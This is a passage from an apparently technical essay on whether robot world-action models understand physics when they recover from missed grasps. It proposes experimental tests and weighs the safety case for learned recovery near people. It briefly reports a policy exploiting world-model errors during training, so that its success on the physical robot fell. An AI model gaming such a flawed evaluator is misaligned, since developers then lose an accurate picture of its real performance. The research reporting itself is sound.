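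Better prediction did not lead to better control. On LIBERO, average task success was 96.6% with CureWM and 96.8% with ordinary data. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, brief training on altered grasps made the model's values more sensitive to changed actions, but its success at opening a drawer fell from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Longer training raised this to 26.

### Learning from a robot's own play

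In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) collected failures by leaving a robot to handle objects with little supervision. A vision-language model proposes a task from an image of the table, and a VLA attempts it. The wording of the tasks varies because an unfamiliar verb or description often makes the VLA move differently. The recordings contain many missed grasps, collisions and slips. The robot could run for up to eight hours without help, including overnight, and the team collected 30 hours of recordings in total.

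They trained versions of Ctrl-World on this robot play and on human demonstrations, then tested them on more than 500 short clips of real attempts. They measured error with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look, so lower is better. With six hours of data each, the error on missed grasps was 0.080 for the model trained on human demonstrations and 0.066 for the model trained on robot play. On successful attempts, their errors were almost equal, at 0.084 and 0.082. With 30 hours of play, the error on missed grasps fell slightly, to 0.064.

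These scores show that play helps most where a model can learn little from demonstrations, but they don't reliably show whether a model predicted the miss. The model trained on demonstrations scored better on missed grasps than on successes, even though Yin and colleagues say that "hallucinated success" was the most common error of the models trained on human data. This is probably because most of the picture stays still after a miss, and a small object wrongly shown in the gripper changes few pixels.

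Varied data alone did not fix the problem. For comparison, people handled the same objects freely, which also produced varied data, but the model trained on it made blurry predictions and was the worst at estimating how well policies would perform. Yin and colleagues suggest that the human movements were too unlike those of the policies. They also say that robot play reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them.

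### Errors in the videos that WAMs follow

The models in these tests received commands from outside, whereas DreamZero follows a video that it generates itself. Ye and colleagues attribute most of its failures to errors in that video, but the two examples they show have little to do with contact. In one, the robot should draw on a whiteboard, but it passes the marker between its hands. In the other, it picks up bread before opening the oven, then gets stuck at the oven door with the bread in its gripper. Both videos begin with physically possible movements, which the robot made. They show a bad plan, so they aren't evidence that DreamZero mispredicts a missed grasp.

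Errors in depth and contact are closer to the cup problem. 1X says its generated videos can look plausible while getting depth, geometry or contact subtly wrong, and that NEO succeeds close to 0% of the time when it executes a bad video. NEO follows such a video to the end before it takes a new image.

*GreenWAM* (2026) reaches a different conclusion from DreamZero's developers. It reviews 20 randomly chosen failures of its own WAM in clean scenes. In 19 of them, the generated video correctly showed what the robot went on to do, including the bad outcome, such as an object dropped beside its target. The robot carried out the failing movement anyway. In scenes with random changes, 13 of 20 failures came from the policy's perception of the scene. In some of these, the video didn't match what happened. In others, the robot grasped the wrong object, and the video showed it doing so. The samples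 are small, but they suggest that incorrect video is mainly a problem in unfamiliar scenes.

### When a wrong prediction misleads the robot

Predicting a missed grasp and acting well after one are different abilities. Cosmos Policy completes nearly all of its ordinary tasks, although its value estimates can't distinguish failing actions from successful ones. GreenWAM's policy can generate a video of itself failing and still carry out the action, because it has no mechanism for rejecting actions with bad predicted results.

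A policy that keeps receiving camera images can therefore mispredict a grasp and still recover. If DreamZero wrongly predicts that the cup will rise, real images of the cup on the table soon replace that prediction, and recovery depends on what it predicts next. Duan and colleagues gave the models only the opening image of a recording, and Xu and colleagues asked for a prediction from just before the commands changed, so neither group measured whether that next prediction is correct.

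Optimism may even be useful when the video serves as a plan, since the robot needs a video that shows the task being finished. *Completion Aware Guidance for World Action Models* (2026) tries to correct videos that leave the task incomplete, without retraining the model. With this guidance, DreamZero's average success on three simulated tasks rose from 69% to 75%, a difference of about nine runs in 150, which could be chance. The plan still has to be physically possible, so a video in which the cup jumps into closed fingers doesn't help.

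Optimism is much more harmful when a robot chooses between actions by comparing their predicted outcomes. Suppose it considers eight ways to grasp the cup, all of which would fail. Even in CureWM's best result, 30% of failures look like successes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the eight grasps looks successful is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, and the robot would then attempt it. Xu and colleagues tried choosing the highest-value action from several and found no statistically established improvement in task success.

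Practice inside a world model has a related weakness. If the generated video shows a lifted cup after a near miss, the policy earns the same reward as for a proper grasp and never sees the empty gripper from which it should learn to recover. Yin and colleagues saw a policy exploit such errors in the model trained on demonstrations, and its success on the physical robot fell. Practice in the model trained on robot play raised real-world success by up to 65% and taught the policy to scoop up objects in ways its demonstrations didn't show.

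Testing a policy only inside the model can be just as misleading. Let s be the policy's real success rate, m the share of successes that the model scores as failures, and o the share of failures that it scores as successes. The success rate measured inside the model is:

apparent success = s × (1 − m) + (1 − s) × o

With the LIBERO-Goal figures for ordinary training data (m = 0.31 and o = 0.80), a policy that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 70% of the time. One that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 79% of the time, so the test would rank the much worse policy higher. With CureWM's figures, the two would appear to succeed 59% and 33% of the time, which puts them in the right order but is still far from the true rates. These calculations assume that the policies' errors resemble those in the test set, and Xu and colleagues did not try to rank policies.

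Yin and colleagues ran 18 policies both on the robot and inside their models. The success rates predicted by the model trained on robot play had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones. A model like this could help developers decide which policies to try on a robot first. But a model that overstated every success rate by 20 percentage points would have the same correlation, so developers can't tell from the correlation how often a policy will miss.

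## Tests that would tell physical understanding from lucky imitation

To find out whether knowledge of physics produced a robot's correction, an experimenter has to change the physical cause of the failure and see whether the correction changes with it. A filmed recovery doesn't show this, and neither does an accurate prediction of a miss.

A policy has physical understanding, in a testable sense, if its correction changes appropriately when the physical cause of the failure changes, including in cases its training data do not cover. If a cup slips because it is full, the robot should grip it harder. If the fingers close 3 cm to the left of the cup, the robot should aim further right. The correction should also stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the colour of the cup. This definition does not depend on what happens inside the network.

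### Searching the data for corrections

We can't tell whether a failure is new to a robot without knowing what its training data contain, so the first test is to audit the data for recoveries the robot could be copying. In robot recordings, software can look for a gripper that closes fully, opens and closes again near the same object. In *Is Success All You Need?*, Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) propose total gripper movement as a measure for scoring test runs, and it could also help with this audit. It adds up every change in the distance between the fingers, so a fumbled grasp raises it. In one of their examples, π0.5 dropped a bowl and picked it up again, and the standard success rate counted the run like any other success.

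Web video has no gripper readings, so people or another model have to watch samples of it to look for corrections. If they check n random clips and find none, they can be 95% confident that corrections make up less than about 3/n of the collection. After 3,000 clips, that limit is 0.1%, which still allows up to 100,000 corrections in a collection of 100 million clips. Sampling therefore can't rule out that the model saw a correction, even if it shows that corrections are rare. Claims about unseen failures are more believable for odd failures that people seldom film, such as a cup stuck to the table by a hidden magnet.

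### Forcing misses that the robot never practised

In a forced miss, the experimenter makes a grasp fail on purpose and records what the policy does next. For example, software could shift the arm 3 cm sideways just before the gripper closes, then return control to the policy. All policies then face the same failure, including those that rarely miss on their own. The experimenter should record separately whether the robot reopens its gripper, grasps the cup and puts it on the shelf, because only the last is recovery.

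To rule out copying, researchers would remove a whole type of failure from the robot data, train the policy and then cause failures of that type. The result depends on how different the removed failures are from the rest. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) showed how large this effect can be in video generators. They trained the models from scratch on simple simulated scenes, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. For a ball moving at constant speed, one model's velocity error was 0.012 at speeds within the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010, but 0.427 at speeds outside it. Larger models and up to 100 times more video did not reliably reduce the error outside the range.

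Kang and colleagues found that the models imitated the most similar training example instead of applying a general rule. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions could make a slow ball reverse direction mid-motion. The models did better with new combinations of familiar objects. People judged 67% of the generated videos physically abnormal when the training data covered six combinations, and 10% when it covered 60 combinations and included ten times as many videos.

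These models had at most 456 million parameters, far fewer than DreamZero's 14 billion, so the error rates are out of date, but the design is still useful for robots. Researchers could test a 2 cm miss after training on misses of 1 cm and 3 cm, then a combination of two familiar problems, such as a tipped cup behind a cereal box. A policy could solve both by blending examples it has seen. Solving the cup on the magnet that way would be much harder.

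### Scenes that look alike but behave differently

A test could use two opaque cups that look identical. One is full of sand, so it rises slightly and then slips out of a normal grip. The other is empty but sits on a hidden magnet, so it doesn't move when the robot lifts. The robot's first attempt should be the same with both cups. If it isn't, a visible clue has probably revealed which cup is which. On its second attempt, the robot should grip the full cup more firmly but tilt the empty one off the magnet. The experimenter also has to check that the cameras or force sensors recorded a difference during the first lift, because without one, a policy could choose the right correction only by chance.

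A policy that ignores the cause can't do well on such pairs. If it chooses the firmer grip with probability q and tilts the cup otherwise, its chance of choosing correctly in both scenes is:

q × (1 − q) ≤ 25%

Over 20 independent pairs, it would have at most a 1.4% chance of getting ten or more completely right, so a fairly small experiment can detect a strong response to the physical cause.

The instruction must not reveal the answer either. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a video model shows an apple falling, the cause may be the text prompt rather than anything the model has learned about physics. Both scenes should therefore use the same words, such as "put the cup on the shelf", without mentioning weight or magnets. *MultiEcho* (2026) cites a similar benchmark for video models, CRONOS, which compares the quality of generated video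 across matched visual and physical variants.

### Why ordinary recordings cannot replace pairs

After failing to lift a cup, a robot needs to work out what a different action would have done to the same cup. *Counterfactual World Models* (Balestriero, Varaku and LeCun, 2026) proves that a world model can't learn this from ordinary recordings alone, however many it has, because each recorded event shows the result of only one action.

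In their example, a hidden condition U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Action A always produces the outcome U. In one possible world, action B also produces U, and in another it produces 1 − U. Recordings from the two worlds look the same, because each action's outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But if action A has just produced 0.9, action B would have produced 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other. Determining which is right requires extra information, such as paired trials or an assumption about the physics.

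Balestriero and colleagues use an assumption about physics. Imagine a boat that a hidden current pushes off course. The gap between where the world model expected the boat and where it ended up shows what the current did. If the current would have pushed the boat by about the same amount on another heading, the model can reuse that gap:

estimated outcome of B = observed outcome of A + predicted outcome of B − predicted outcome of A

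This works when the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces over a short time. In simulated tasks, the researchers looked for a command that would have reached a goal in an event that had just occurred. Using the outcome of the failed attempt helped more than having a perfect model of the general physics. Their method found such a command in 35% to 69% of events, compared with 9% to 25% for the same world model without the correction and 14% to 23% for a planner that had the true simulator but ignored the observed outcome.

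However, the method is unreliable at contacts. When a simulated pusher might or might not touch a block, the method predicted the block's velocity less accurately than a model that ignored the outcome, even when it used average outcomes taken directly from the simulator. A missed grasp is probably similar, since a small movement of the fingers can decide whether they hold the cup. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a world model for robot handling that infers hidden physical properties and then compares candidate actions in the same situation. Paired trials are still the safer way to test a policy after a missed grasp.

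The same experiments suggest another useful test, which is to force the same miss repeatedly. Over three consecutive steps, the correction raised success from 4–25% to 11–51% when the disturbance stayed the same, but changed it by only −4 to +6 percentage points when the disturbance changed at every step. Software could shift every reach by the cup robot 3 cm to the left, instead of only one. A policy that uses the results of its earlier misses should begin to aim further right, while one that starts over on each attempt would miss every time.

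### Separating video from other causes

Even if a policy chooses the right correction in paired scenes, it may have learned to do so from robot data. Researchers could isolate the effect of video by training the same policy on the same robot data with and without video pretraining, then forcing the same misses. A policy without pretraining might perform too poorly overall for the comparison to mean much. A better control would be to pretrain it on the same clips with their frames shuffled, which keeps the objects and backgrounds but removes the natural motion. Another version could leave out clips in which people try again after failing. If recovery fell sharply without them, the useful part of the video was probably the examples of retrying rather than the physics.

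Each version also needs several training runs, because chance differences between runs can be large, as they were for CureWM.

The baseline is a simple rule that opens the gripper, returns the arm to its starting position and restarts the policy. Because the experimenter caused the miss, the rule can receive a perfect signal that the grasp failed. Restarting the ordinary grasping policy produced more than half of the gain from retries in the FoRe tests, so the rule could be hard to beat on L1 failures. If a WAM recovers from 30% of misses and the rule from 40%, the WAM's recoveries are not evidence that it needs a physical model to recover.

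A further test replaces the model's predicted video with a wrong one. After a missed grasp, the experimenter could replace a video of the gripper going back for the cup with one of it carrying on to the shelf. If the arm heads for the shelf, its actions depend on the prediction. If it still goes back for the cup, the correction came from somewhere else in the policy. As a control, the experimenter should also swap in a correct video from another run, because any unfamiliar video might disrupt the movement.

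Not every design allows this test. Ma, Chen and colleagues compared four designs, one of which predicts only during training and so has no predicted future to replace. The design with a separate predictor would be the easiest to test. In the other two, the experimenter would have to replace features inside the network. With DreamZero, the experimenter would have to hold the video fixed while the network generates the commands.

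### How many misses a test needs

Suppose a policy with video pretraining recovers from 30% of forced misses and the same policy without it recovers from 15%. Researchers usually want at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and an 80% chance of finding a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. With p₁ and p₂ as the two recovery rates and p̄ as their average, the number of misses needed per policy is:

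n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.30, p₂ = 0.15 and p̄ = 0.225, this gives about 121 misses per policy, or 242 in all. At two minutes per miss, including resetting the scene, the experiment would take about eight hours. Yu and Qiu had only 26 to 39 recovery opportunities per policy in their tests on a physical arm. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more misses, about 900 per policy to tell 20% from 15%.

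The calculation assumes that the misses are independent. If researchers repeat ten misses in each of about 12 scenes, results within a scene will tend to be similar. With a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same scene, they would need 1.9 times as many misses (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 230 per policy.

A demonstration with ten trials provides much less evidence. If a robot recovers in three of the ten, the 95% Wilson interval for its true recovery rate runs from 11% to 60%. A policy with a true rate of 15% would do at least that well in 18% of such demonstrations. If two policies with true rates of 30% and 15% each had ten trials, the better one would tie or lose about 29% of the time. Even ten recoveries out of ten are compatible with a true rate of 72%, and they don't show what caused the recoveries.

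With enough trials, the combination of results would favour one explanation over another.

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| The robot recovers from types of miss in its data but not from types held out | It copies corrections |
| It does no better than the simple rule and keeps missing when every reach is 3 cm off | It starts the task over |
| Its second attempts vary, but not with the physical cause | Chance |
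| Its corrections fit the cause equally often with and without video pretraining | It learned them from robot data |
| Video pretraining makes fitting corrections more common, but the arm ignores a wrong future | Video shaped the policy's internal features, and the explicit prediction matters little |
| Video pretraining makes fitting corrections more common, and the arm follows a wrong future | The policy uses a learned physical model when it acts |

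The last result would be the best evidence for the hope behind WAMs, if the corrections also fit causes absent from the data. A robot could recover from different failures in different ways, so researchers should report results by type of miss.

### What probes of learned models have found

Researchers have tested for physical knowledge more thoroughly in simple prediction models than in robot policies. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² above 0.9999). The researchers then trained it further to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that matched its answers.

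The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. If the model had learned that law, one formula should have worked for all five samples. Three of the formulas didn't depend on the distance between the planet and its sun. A comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues' inductive-bias probe trains a model on a small new task and checks whether it generalises according to the real state of the world. Models trained to predict moves in the board game Othello often reconstructed the wrong board but still got the legal moves right, having kept enough information about the position for their original task. Similarly, a policy trained on clean demonstrations might keep the information needed for the next successful movement but not whether the robot's fingers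 touched the cup.

A robot version of the probe could use a few recoveries in which all the heavy cups are red and all the light ones are blue, and then swap the colours. A policy that has learned about weight should respond to how the cup moves, while one that relies on appearance would grip the light red cup too hard. This is a realistic worry because the video models of Kang and colleagues prioritised colour over size, velocity and shape when matching a new scene to their training examples.

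Not all transformers fail to find Newton's law. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the earlier model's failure partly to its dividing positions into thousands of separate bins, which hid how close two positions were. They used continuous positions, added noise during training and varied how many positions in the orbit the model received. When it received only two, a linear readout of its internal values recovered the gravitational force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When it received 100, the readout recovered the force less accurately, but recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly.

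A readout of this kind shows that the model contains the information, but not that it uses it. Swapping the predicted futures therefore matters for a WAM, in addition to any search of its internal features.

In newer tests, video generators have the most trouble with the kinds of event that follow a failed grasp. *Physion-Eval* (2026) reports that realism drops sharply when objects interact or change irreversibly. Dropped plates, for example, stay intact. In *Apple-π* (2026), models did worse when the result of one physical law became the starting point for another, as when a pushed cup slides and then falls. *VGI-Bench* (2026) finds that when the demand to show a goal is strong, models may violate physical causality to produce a picture that looks like success. In one example, a laptop tilts up but the cup on its lid doesn't roll down. A WAM also generates its video to fulfil an instruction,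 so it could be prone to the same error after a miss, though none of these three benchmarks measures robot recovery.

### When dependable behaviour is enough

An engineer could reply that a robot that recovers dependably is useful however it does so. The planetary experiments give this reply some support, since the model that represented the ellipse predicted orbits more accurately than the one that represented the force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues speculate that representing the force would matter for orbits unlike any in the training data.

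The reply holds when people can list the failures that matter and test enough of each. A packing robot might handle one type of cup on a fixed table, with software that stops it whenever anything else appears. If it recovers from 300 independent forced misses without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 1%. This bound applies whether the robot starts over or uses a physical model, as long as the cups, the table and the policy stay the same.

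Nobody can list every way a cup might slip, stick or tip over in a home kitchen. The 300 results give little evidence about how the robot would handle a failure unlike any of them, so trusting it requires a reason to expect that its corrections will carry over. Paired scenes and held-out misses can provide one, because a policy that has repeatedly matched its corrections to unfamiliar causes is more likely to handle the next unfamiliar cause than one that has only repeated familiar retries.

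## The case for relying on learned recovery near people

No engineer can list every way a robot might fail in a home, so hand-written responses will always miss some failures. A robot with no response to a failure has to stop and wait for someone to reach in, free the object and restart the robot. Stopping can itself be dangerous, because a walking robot may fall over or a gripper may drop a hot pan. A robot that could recover on its own might therefore be safer for the people around it, as well as more useful.

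### Failures that nobody can list

In 2025, 1X said that physically testing each policy for its home robot NEO in every situation it could meet would take several lifetimes. A rough calculation makes this believable. Suppose a developer tests 6,000 combinations of 50 objects, 20 kinds of surface and six types of failure. With 300 forced misses per combination, at two minutes per miss, the tests would take 60,000 hours, or almost seven years nonstop. The developer might have to repeat them for each new version of the policy.

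Prather and Keller (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, written for a study group at the engineering association IEEE. They say that there are more possible tests for a humanoid than anyone could realistically write, and that nobody has proved that good results on predefined tests carry over to real work.

Testing learned recovery is therefore as hard as writing responses by hand. 1X does much of its testing inside a world model, but the company says the model performs poorly with objects absent from its training data. With too little data, the model predicted that an air fryer's tray and body would slide off the counter as one piece. The model is likely to be least accurate on the unusual failures that people didn't list.

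A hand-written response can also be general. "Stop and call someone" covers every failure the robot can detect, including those nobody foresaw. The variety of failures is therefore a good reason to expect learned recovery to finish more tasks, but it is a reason to expect fewer injuries only if stopping and calling someone has risks of its own.

### Injuries to people who clear faults

When a factory robot can't recover from a failure, someone has to fix it, and that work can be dangerous. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths involving robots. The records mention maintenance in 24 of these deaths, but only 17 of those records describe the work. In 12 of the 17, someone was unjamming the machine, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator,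 also cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during programming, maintenance, repair or setup rather than normal operation.

These figures don't give the risk of a single visit, because nobody counted how often workers cleared a fault without being hurt. Layne also thinks his keyword search missed some deaths, and that the true number during maintenance may be higher because many records lack detail.

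A factory could remove much of this danger without learned recovery. In the investigated deaths that Layne describes, the robot still had power or could restart. He recommends shutting the power off completely and locking the switch before anyone goes near the robot. Supporters of learned recovery could reply that people skip such steps, especially when a robot gets stuck several times a shift and freeing it takes a few seconds. That seems plausible, but Layne's data don't test it.

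One of the deaths is evidence against learned recovery as much as for it. A laser-guided forklift started up again while a worker was removing debris from it, and crushed the worker. A robot that pauses after a missed grasp and then reaches for the cup again could do the same to someone who thinks it has stopped.

Most injuries are much less serious. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims. About 85% involved only medical care or at most a week off work. They classified the claims by type of robot, but not by whether the worker was clearing a fault. Of the 724 claims for which they could tell whether the robot had power, 202 involved a robot that was off. Switching the robot off therefore doesn't prevent every injury, since people can still slip or strain their backs. If the robot recovers without anyone having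 to visit it, those injuries don't happen either.

But about three quarters of the Ohio claims involved people working with a robot in a shared space. Ordinary operation near people seems to cause many injuries too, although Suresh and colleagues couldn't calculate a rate because they had no figures for hours worked. Extra recovery movements in that space add to people's exposure.

It is also unclear how far factory data apply to homes. About 87% of the Ohio claims involved robots fixed in place. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), an analysis of 77 accidents from OSHA's reports of severe injuries, stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke people's legs and feet. NEO weighs 30 kg and has a soft body, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. Freeing its hand from a drawer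 is therefore probably much less dangerous than entering a welding cell. This weakens the argument, because failures are most varied in homes, where visits to a robot are less dangerous than in factories.

### How many visits recovery would avoid

Suppose a robot makes 60 grasps an hour and misses 1% of them. That is 0.6 misses an hour, or 4.8 in an eight-hour shift. If r is the recovery rate, and every miss that the robot can't repair needs one visit from a person, then:

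visits per shift = 4.8 × (1 − r)

The first three rates in the table come from tests described earlier, and the last two are hypothetical.

| Recovery rate | Source of the rate | Visits avoided per shift | Visits left per shift | Visits avoided in 250 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Cosmos-Predict2-Policy, simple retries in simulation | 0.72 | 4.08 | 180 |
| 31% | π0.5 on the SO-101 arm | 1.49 | 3.31 | 372 |
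| 48% | OpenVLA-OFT, simple retries in simulation | 2.30 | 2.50 | 576 |
| 90% | Hypothetical | 4.32 | 0.48 | 1,080 |
| 99% | Hypothetical | 4.75 | 0.05 | 1,188 |

Even a poor recovery rate would save one robot's attendants 180 visits in a working year. However, if a simple rule of opening the gripper and starting again already fixed 40% of the misses, a learned policy that fixed 48% would save only 0.38 more visits a shift, compared with 2.30 if the robot had no such rule.

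Fewer visits don't necessarily mean fewer injuries, because the robot now moves near people after every miss. Let h be the chance that a visit injures someone, and m the chance that a recovery attempt does. With learned recovery, each miss leads to one attempt, followed by a visit if the attempt fails. The risk falls only if:

m + (1 − r) × h < h, which simplifies to m < r × h

At a recovery rate of 31%, an attempt is worth trying only if it is less than about a third as dangerous as a visit. At 90%, it can be almost as dangerous. When the robot isn't working near people and nobody is within reach, an attempt poses almost no danger, so recovery is almost always worth trying.

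The formula also assumes that a failed attempt leaves the scene no worse than before. If the robot knocks a glass onto the floor while trying to recover, the person who comes to help has to deal with that too. Suppose visits after a failed attempt are 1.5 times as dangerous. At a recovery rate of 31%, the remaining visits would carry 0.69 × 1.5 = 1.035 times the original risk. Learned recovery would then cause slightly more injuries, even if the robot's recovery movements never hurt anyone.

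None of the accident studies measured h, and none measured m for a learned policy. The table is good evidence that recovery would save labour, but it can't show that the recovery movements are harmless.

### Help from a remote operator

A person can also free a stuck robot remotely. According to 1X's *NEO* product page, early owners get "basic autonomy", and a 1X employee can supervise the robot remotely at scheduled times for complex tasks it hasn't learned. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that 1X regards remote operation as a temporary step towards full autonomy, and that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree has told customers something similar.

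Remote help works better for planned chores than for sudden failures. According to SMARTmania, owners have to book a session and then give the operator access by voice or phone. If NEO drops a glass in the afternoon and the session is in the evening, the owner will probably clean up the broken glass. Owners who are free can also steer the robot themselves from anywhere with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset.

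Human control doesn't make the robot's movements safe either. In one of the first press trials, a person steered NEO throughout, and it still took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A fair comparison would therefore measure learned recovery against a remote operator who sometimes makes mistakes.

Still, 1X's use of remote staff suggests that the company doesn't yet expect NEO to handle unfamiliar tasks alone. The hardware has improved since the first trials. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes new hands with touch sensing and force control, but says that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

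### Robots that fall when they stop

Braking the joints and cutting the power usually makes an arm bolted to a table safe. Prather and Keller say that a humanoid may still be unsafe after this, because engineers have to assume that a locked pose is unstable. Current humanoids average 163 cm and 66 kg. If the centre of mass is halfway up, a fall releases roughly 530 joules, about as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from more than five metres. Prather and Keller warn that the robot could trap a pet, a toddler or an older person underneath.

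The international standards body ISO is drafting a safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance. Its proposal said that existing rules for industrial arms, driverless trucks and personal care robots leave them out. The draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, numbered 25785-1, covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. A committee is still reviewing the draft, and DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it wouldn't apply to NEO in a kitchen.

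A humanoid that has missed a cup, however, can keep its balance without reaching for the cup again. Prather and Keller describe one possible design, in which the robot stands almost still with both feet on the ground when a person comes near, posed so that it would fall away from the person. This requires power and a good balance controller, but the robot doesn't need to know how to regrasp a cup. The danger of falling is a reason to keep balance control running after a failure, but not a reason to rely on the robot to finish the task.

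The two problems overlap when the task upsets the robot's balance. If a humanoid pulls hard on a stuck drawer and the drawer gives way, it has to coordinate its arms and feet. A policy that could predict the drawer's movement might ease off in time. Prather and Keller say that no safety standard directly addresses how handling objects affects stability. They also warn that the movements that prevent a fall, such as recoiling or shifting parts of the body, can create new hazards for people nearby.

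### Hot pans and people who need support

A robot carrying a pan of hot oil shouldn't let go after a failure, and it may not be able to hold still if the pan is slipping. It needs to put the pan down, and the best place depends on how the pan is moving and who is nearby. A rule that always returns the pan to the hob would be wrong if a child were in the way. A policy with a good physical model might find a better place, and it would only have to put the pan down safely, which is easier than completing the original task.

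Manufacturers can avoid this situation altogether. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that, according to 1X's chief executive, NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, and SMARTmania says that 1X blocks all cooking at first. ISO's draft likewise excludes the hazards of dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids. Engineers can also choose a gripper that stays closed when the power fails, though this doesn't help if a pan slips.

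A robot most needs to recover from failures when it is holding a person. If its grip slips while it is helping someone out of bed, it can't safely let go, and freezing could leave the person hanging in an awkward position. Completing the movement may be the safest option. Prather and Keller quote IEC 63310, a standard for robots that assist with daily living, under which some robots that help people move should be able to finish their intended tasks. They also say that the current standard for collaborative robots doesn't cover holding people.

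This need doesn't mean that the robot can meet it. Suppose a robot's grip slips once in 1,000 lifts and its policy recovers half the time, slightly better than the best policy did on simple retries in LIBERO-Recover. Someone who needs four lifts a day would lose the robot's support about once every 16 months. With a 99% recovery rate, this would happen about once every 68 years. No policy in the tests described here came close to that rate, and those tests used bowls, blocks and snacks, not people.

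## The case against relying on it

A robot that needs to recover from a failure has often misjudged the scene. If it misses a cup because its shifted camera shows the cup 3 cm from its true position, it will plan the second grasp with the same camera. Opponents of relying on recovery argue that a robot therefore deserves the least trust when it has to correct itself. They add that nobody could realistically do enough testing to show that its corrections are safe.

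### One error can spoil both attempts

Misses are not a random sample of grasps, because they come mostly from the scenes that a policy handles badly. Suppose 1% of the cups are transparent, and the robot grasps those only 20% of the time but all others 99.8% of the time. Its overall miss rate is:

0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.002 ≈ 1%

About 80% of those misses involve transparent cups. If the robot tries again with the same skill, it succeeds in:

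0.80 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.998 ≈ 36%

of cases. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time at the first attempt would therefore succeed about a third of the time at the second, even if the miss changed nothing in the scene.

Liu and colleagues describe a simulated robot that had to open the top drawer of a cabinet. It never got a useful grip on the drawer, but went on to make a placing movement near a plate. They think that such policies rely on familiar sequences of movements and don't check whether the last movement worked. This reliance allowed the error and also kept the robot from detecting it, so observing the scene again was of little use.

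A world model that wrongly predicted success for the first grasp may well make the same mistake on the second. This is less likely when the first attempt reveals something new, such as the weight of a full cup, and the policy can use that information.

### Retries that make the scene worse

Liu and colleagues measure how much ability a policy loses after a failure with a figure they call recovery degradation:

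recovery degradation = 1 − (success after failure + ε) / (success before failure + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A value of 0 means the policy does as well as before, and a value near 1 means it has lost almost all of its earlier success. In the tasks about a bowl's position, average success fell from 15.0% to 6.7%, a degradation of about 55%. In the tasks with varied goals, it fell from 35.5% to 4.0%, or about 89%.

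Success was also lower in the period after a failure than at the failure itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because policies keep retrying an action that has failed, often with worse consequences each time. The makeup of their benchmark fits this explanation, since harder levels have a larger share of scenarios from after a failed task.

In one example, a bowl stood between the arm and a wine bottle. The model had already trained on recovery recordings, but it reached straight for the bottle, hit the bowl and left the objects further from a state it could repair. After some failures, the arm also ended up twisted or close to the limit of its reach, and the people who recorded corrections sometimes had to move it back to a manageable position before they could touch the object.

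The appendix on repeated failures is less conclusive. Its example is the GR00T run that never succeeded when restarted after the failure. Because the success rate was already zero, later attempts couldn't lower it, so the run shows how much damage the failure did but not how much more the retries caused. Liu and colleagues offer it as an illustration, not a measurement. They also measured task success rather than danger, and a simulated bowl sliding across a table can't injure anyone.

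A simple model shows why persistence can still be a bad policy. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and s the chance that it ruins the scene, for instance by knocking the cup off the table. If neither happens, the robot tries again. Then:

- chance of eventual recovery = p / (p + s)
- average number of attempts = 1 / (p + s)

If each attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding (p) and a 10% chance of ruining the scene (s), the robot recovers from 67% of its misses and ruins the scene in the other third. It makes 3.3 attempts per miss on average.

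The extra attempts also change the comparison with sending a person to free the robot. If the robot gets one attempt per miss, that attempt has to be less than r times as dangerous as a visit, where r is the recovery rate. If it keeps trying, each attempt has to be less than p times as dangerous as a visit, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In this example that limit is a fifth, although the overall recovery rate is two thirds. A high recovery rate that depends on many retries is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same rate achieved at the first retry.

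### Movements that people nearby don't expect

People who work beside a robot learn its routine, and after an hour most know where to keep their hands. A recovery breaks this routine. Generalist's robot dealt with a slipping washer in three different ways, and a person standing next to it couldn't have predicted which one it would use.

A failure can also bring people within the robot's reach. Someone who sees an empty gripper hovering over a cup may think the robot has stopped and reach in to straighten the cup just as the robot goes back for it. If the arm moves at half a metre per second and its action chunks last 0.4 seconds, it can travel 20 cm before its policy responds to a new image. Even then, the policy may not respond sensibly if it has never trained on images of a hand beside the cup.

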